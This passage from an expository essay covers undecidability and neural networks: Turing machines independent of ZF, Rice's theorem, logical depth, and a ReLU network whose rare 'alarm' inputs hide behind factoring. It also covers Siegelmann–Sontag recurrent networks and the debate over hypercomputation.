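Mathematicians can in principle derive nearly all their theorems from the axioms of *Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory*, or ZF, but these axioms cannot settle whether certain machines halt. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit example, which had 7,910 states. By August 2025 the record for the smallest such machine was 432 states, and in October 2026 it fell four times in eleven days, partly with the help of AI. The smallest machine listed in BusyBeaverWiki's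 *Logical independence* has 215 states, and Vladimir Reshetnikov announced it on 21 October.

This machine in effect goes through every proof from the ZF axioms and halts if it finds one that 0 = 1. It therefore runs forever if and only if the axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove that the machine runs forever. ZF cannot prove that the machine halts either, provided that everything it proves about such machines is true.

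The machine takes about 4,190 bits to describe, less than a third as many as ARC's 432-parameter network. Its designer knows exactly what it does and why. Mathematicians who accept stronger axioms can also prove that it never halts, but another machine can search for a contradiction in those axioms. The smallest machine whose halting ZF cannot decide may have far fewer than 215 states. Blanchard and colleagues mention a conjecture by Aaronson that 20 are enough.

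### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that the obstacle to deciding whether programs halt also applies to every question about what they output. If a property depends only on a program's output for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program has the property.

No algorithm can, for example, always tell whether a program ever outputs the word "attack". Given any Turing machine M, one can write a program that runs M and outputs "attack" if M halts. An algorithm that always gave the right answer for such programs would decide whether every M halts, which no algorithm can do. If M is Antihydra, the program is only a few lines long, and nobody has been able to prove whether it will ever output the word.

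Rice's theorem, like Richardson's, still allows proofs that settle a particular case or a limited class, such as the five-state proof. It also doesn't apply to facts about the code itself, such as its length, or to what a program does in its first thousand steps on a given input, which anyone can find out by running it.

### Short descriptions that take a long time to use

Kolmogorov complexity does not measure how long the shortest program runs. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed *logical depth* as a measure of this running time. An object is deep if all the shortest or nearly shortest programs that produce it take a long time to run.

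A million 0s are shallow because a very short program can print them quickly. A million random bits are also shallow. The shortest program that prints them is about a million bits long, but it runs quickly because it only has to copy them out.

The list of which five-state machines halt is probably much deeper. A short program can produce it by running each of the 181 million machines for up to 47,176,870 steps. That is at most about 8.6 × 10^15 steps, which would take 100 days at a billion steps per second. The Coq proof takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores, or about ten hours of processor time. It is faster because it uses what people learned about the machines to recognise patterns that rule out halting, but this also makes it longer than the short program, at more than 27,000 lines.

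A short description of a neural network may not explain it. ARC trained its AlgZoo networks on automatically generated examples, so the training code and the random seed would completely describe such a network, however large it was. Someone with this description could recover the weights by repeating the training, but would still have to explain them.

### Networks that run for a fixed time

Most neural networks do a fixed amount of computation and then stop, so the halting problem does not arise for a single pass through a transformer. Anyone can find the output for a given input by running the network, but it can be hard to establish what the network does across all its inputs.

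ReLU networks can carry out any logical operation on 0s and 1s. For example, ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 only if x and y are both 1, and 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. A network can therefore be built to multiply two whole numbers and output 1 only if both are above 1 and their product is a fixed number N. If N is 143 and each input has four bits, only two of the 256 possible pairs, 11 × 13 and 13 × 11, make the network output 1.

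Now suppose that N is the product of two secret primes of 1,000 bits each. Running the network once would still be quick, but finding an input that raises the alarm would require factoring N. The network would have millions of neurons arranged in a regular pattern, so a short program could generate all its weights from the 2,000 bits of N. An inspector could understand the design completely and still not easily find the inputs that raise the alarm.

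The time limit also helps less when a network's outputs feed back into it. A language model runs one pass for each token it writes, and its architecture doesn't determine when it will stop. Real systems have limited memory and running time, so a long enough simulation would show what they do on any one input, but for some programs that could take something like Skelet #1's 10^51 steps.

### Recurrent networks as Turing machines

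In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that recurrent networks of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine, even with only rational weights. The networks' neurons use an activation function that leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets lower values to 0 and sets higher values to 1.

The network stores the tape as two stacks of bits, one for each side of the machine's current position. Each stack is a single neuron's value, written in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The bits 1, 0 become 0.31 in base 4, which is 13/16. Simple arithmetic then gives access to the stack:

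- To read the top bit, compute σ(4q − 2), where q is the stored value. For 13/16, this is σ(1.25) = 1.
- To remove that bit, multiply q by 4 and subtract the top digit. This gives 13/4 − 3 = 1/4, which is 0.1 in base 4 and stands for the remaining bit, 0.
- To add a bit, divide q by 4 and add 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1.

Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the stored values, as in Schmidt-Hieber's construction, so a slope of 4 is enough to read a bit, however long the stack is. Without gaps, the slope must double with every extra bit.

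The weights in this network are simple fractions, and the long strings of digits are in the neurons' values, which change as the network runs. On a real computer those values have limited precision, so the network can simulate a Turing machine only until the tape no longer fits in them. With unlimited precision, a network with simple weights could run Antihydra, and whether its "halt" neuron ever switched on would be an open mathematical problem.

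### Weights with infinitely many digits

Siegelmann and Sontag also considered networks whose weights can be any real numbers. A weight can then contain infinitely many stored answers, called *advice*, which the network looks up instead of working out. For example, if we number all Turing machines, the k-th digit of a weight can record whether the k-th machine halts. A network that reads this digit solves the halting problem, which no ordinary computer program can do.

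A network needs time to read advice from its weights. Siegelmann and Sontag proved that in T steps, a network can use only the first T bits of each weight, up to a constant factor, because one step can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor. If that factor is 4, an error in the 2,100th bit of a value grows to only about 2^(−100) after 1,000 steps. The counting bound therefore applies to any run of limited length, even when the weights have infinitely many digits.

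In *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004), the logician Martin Davis criticised the claim that such networks can compute things that Turing machines cannot. He argued that they produce uncomputable results only because someone has put uncomputable numbers into them as weights. If a computer can calculate every weight to any number of digits, as it can for √2 or π, it can also simulate the network.

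Siegelmann thought that uncomputable constants might occur in nature and affect a physical system even if nobody knew their digits. But physical systems are also noisy, and Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed in 1998 that even a small amount of typical noise reduces networks of this kind to the power of a machine with a fixed, finite memory, which could not use endless advice.

The halting weight illustrates Davis's criticism. The proof of S(5) gives its digits for all five-state machines, but writing down the digits for six-state machines requires already knowing whether Antihydra halts.
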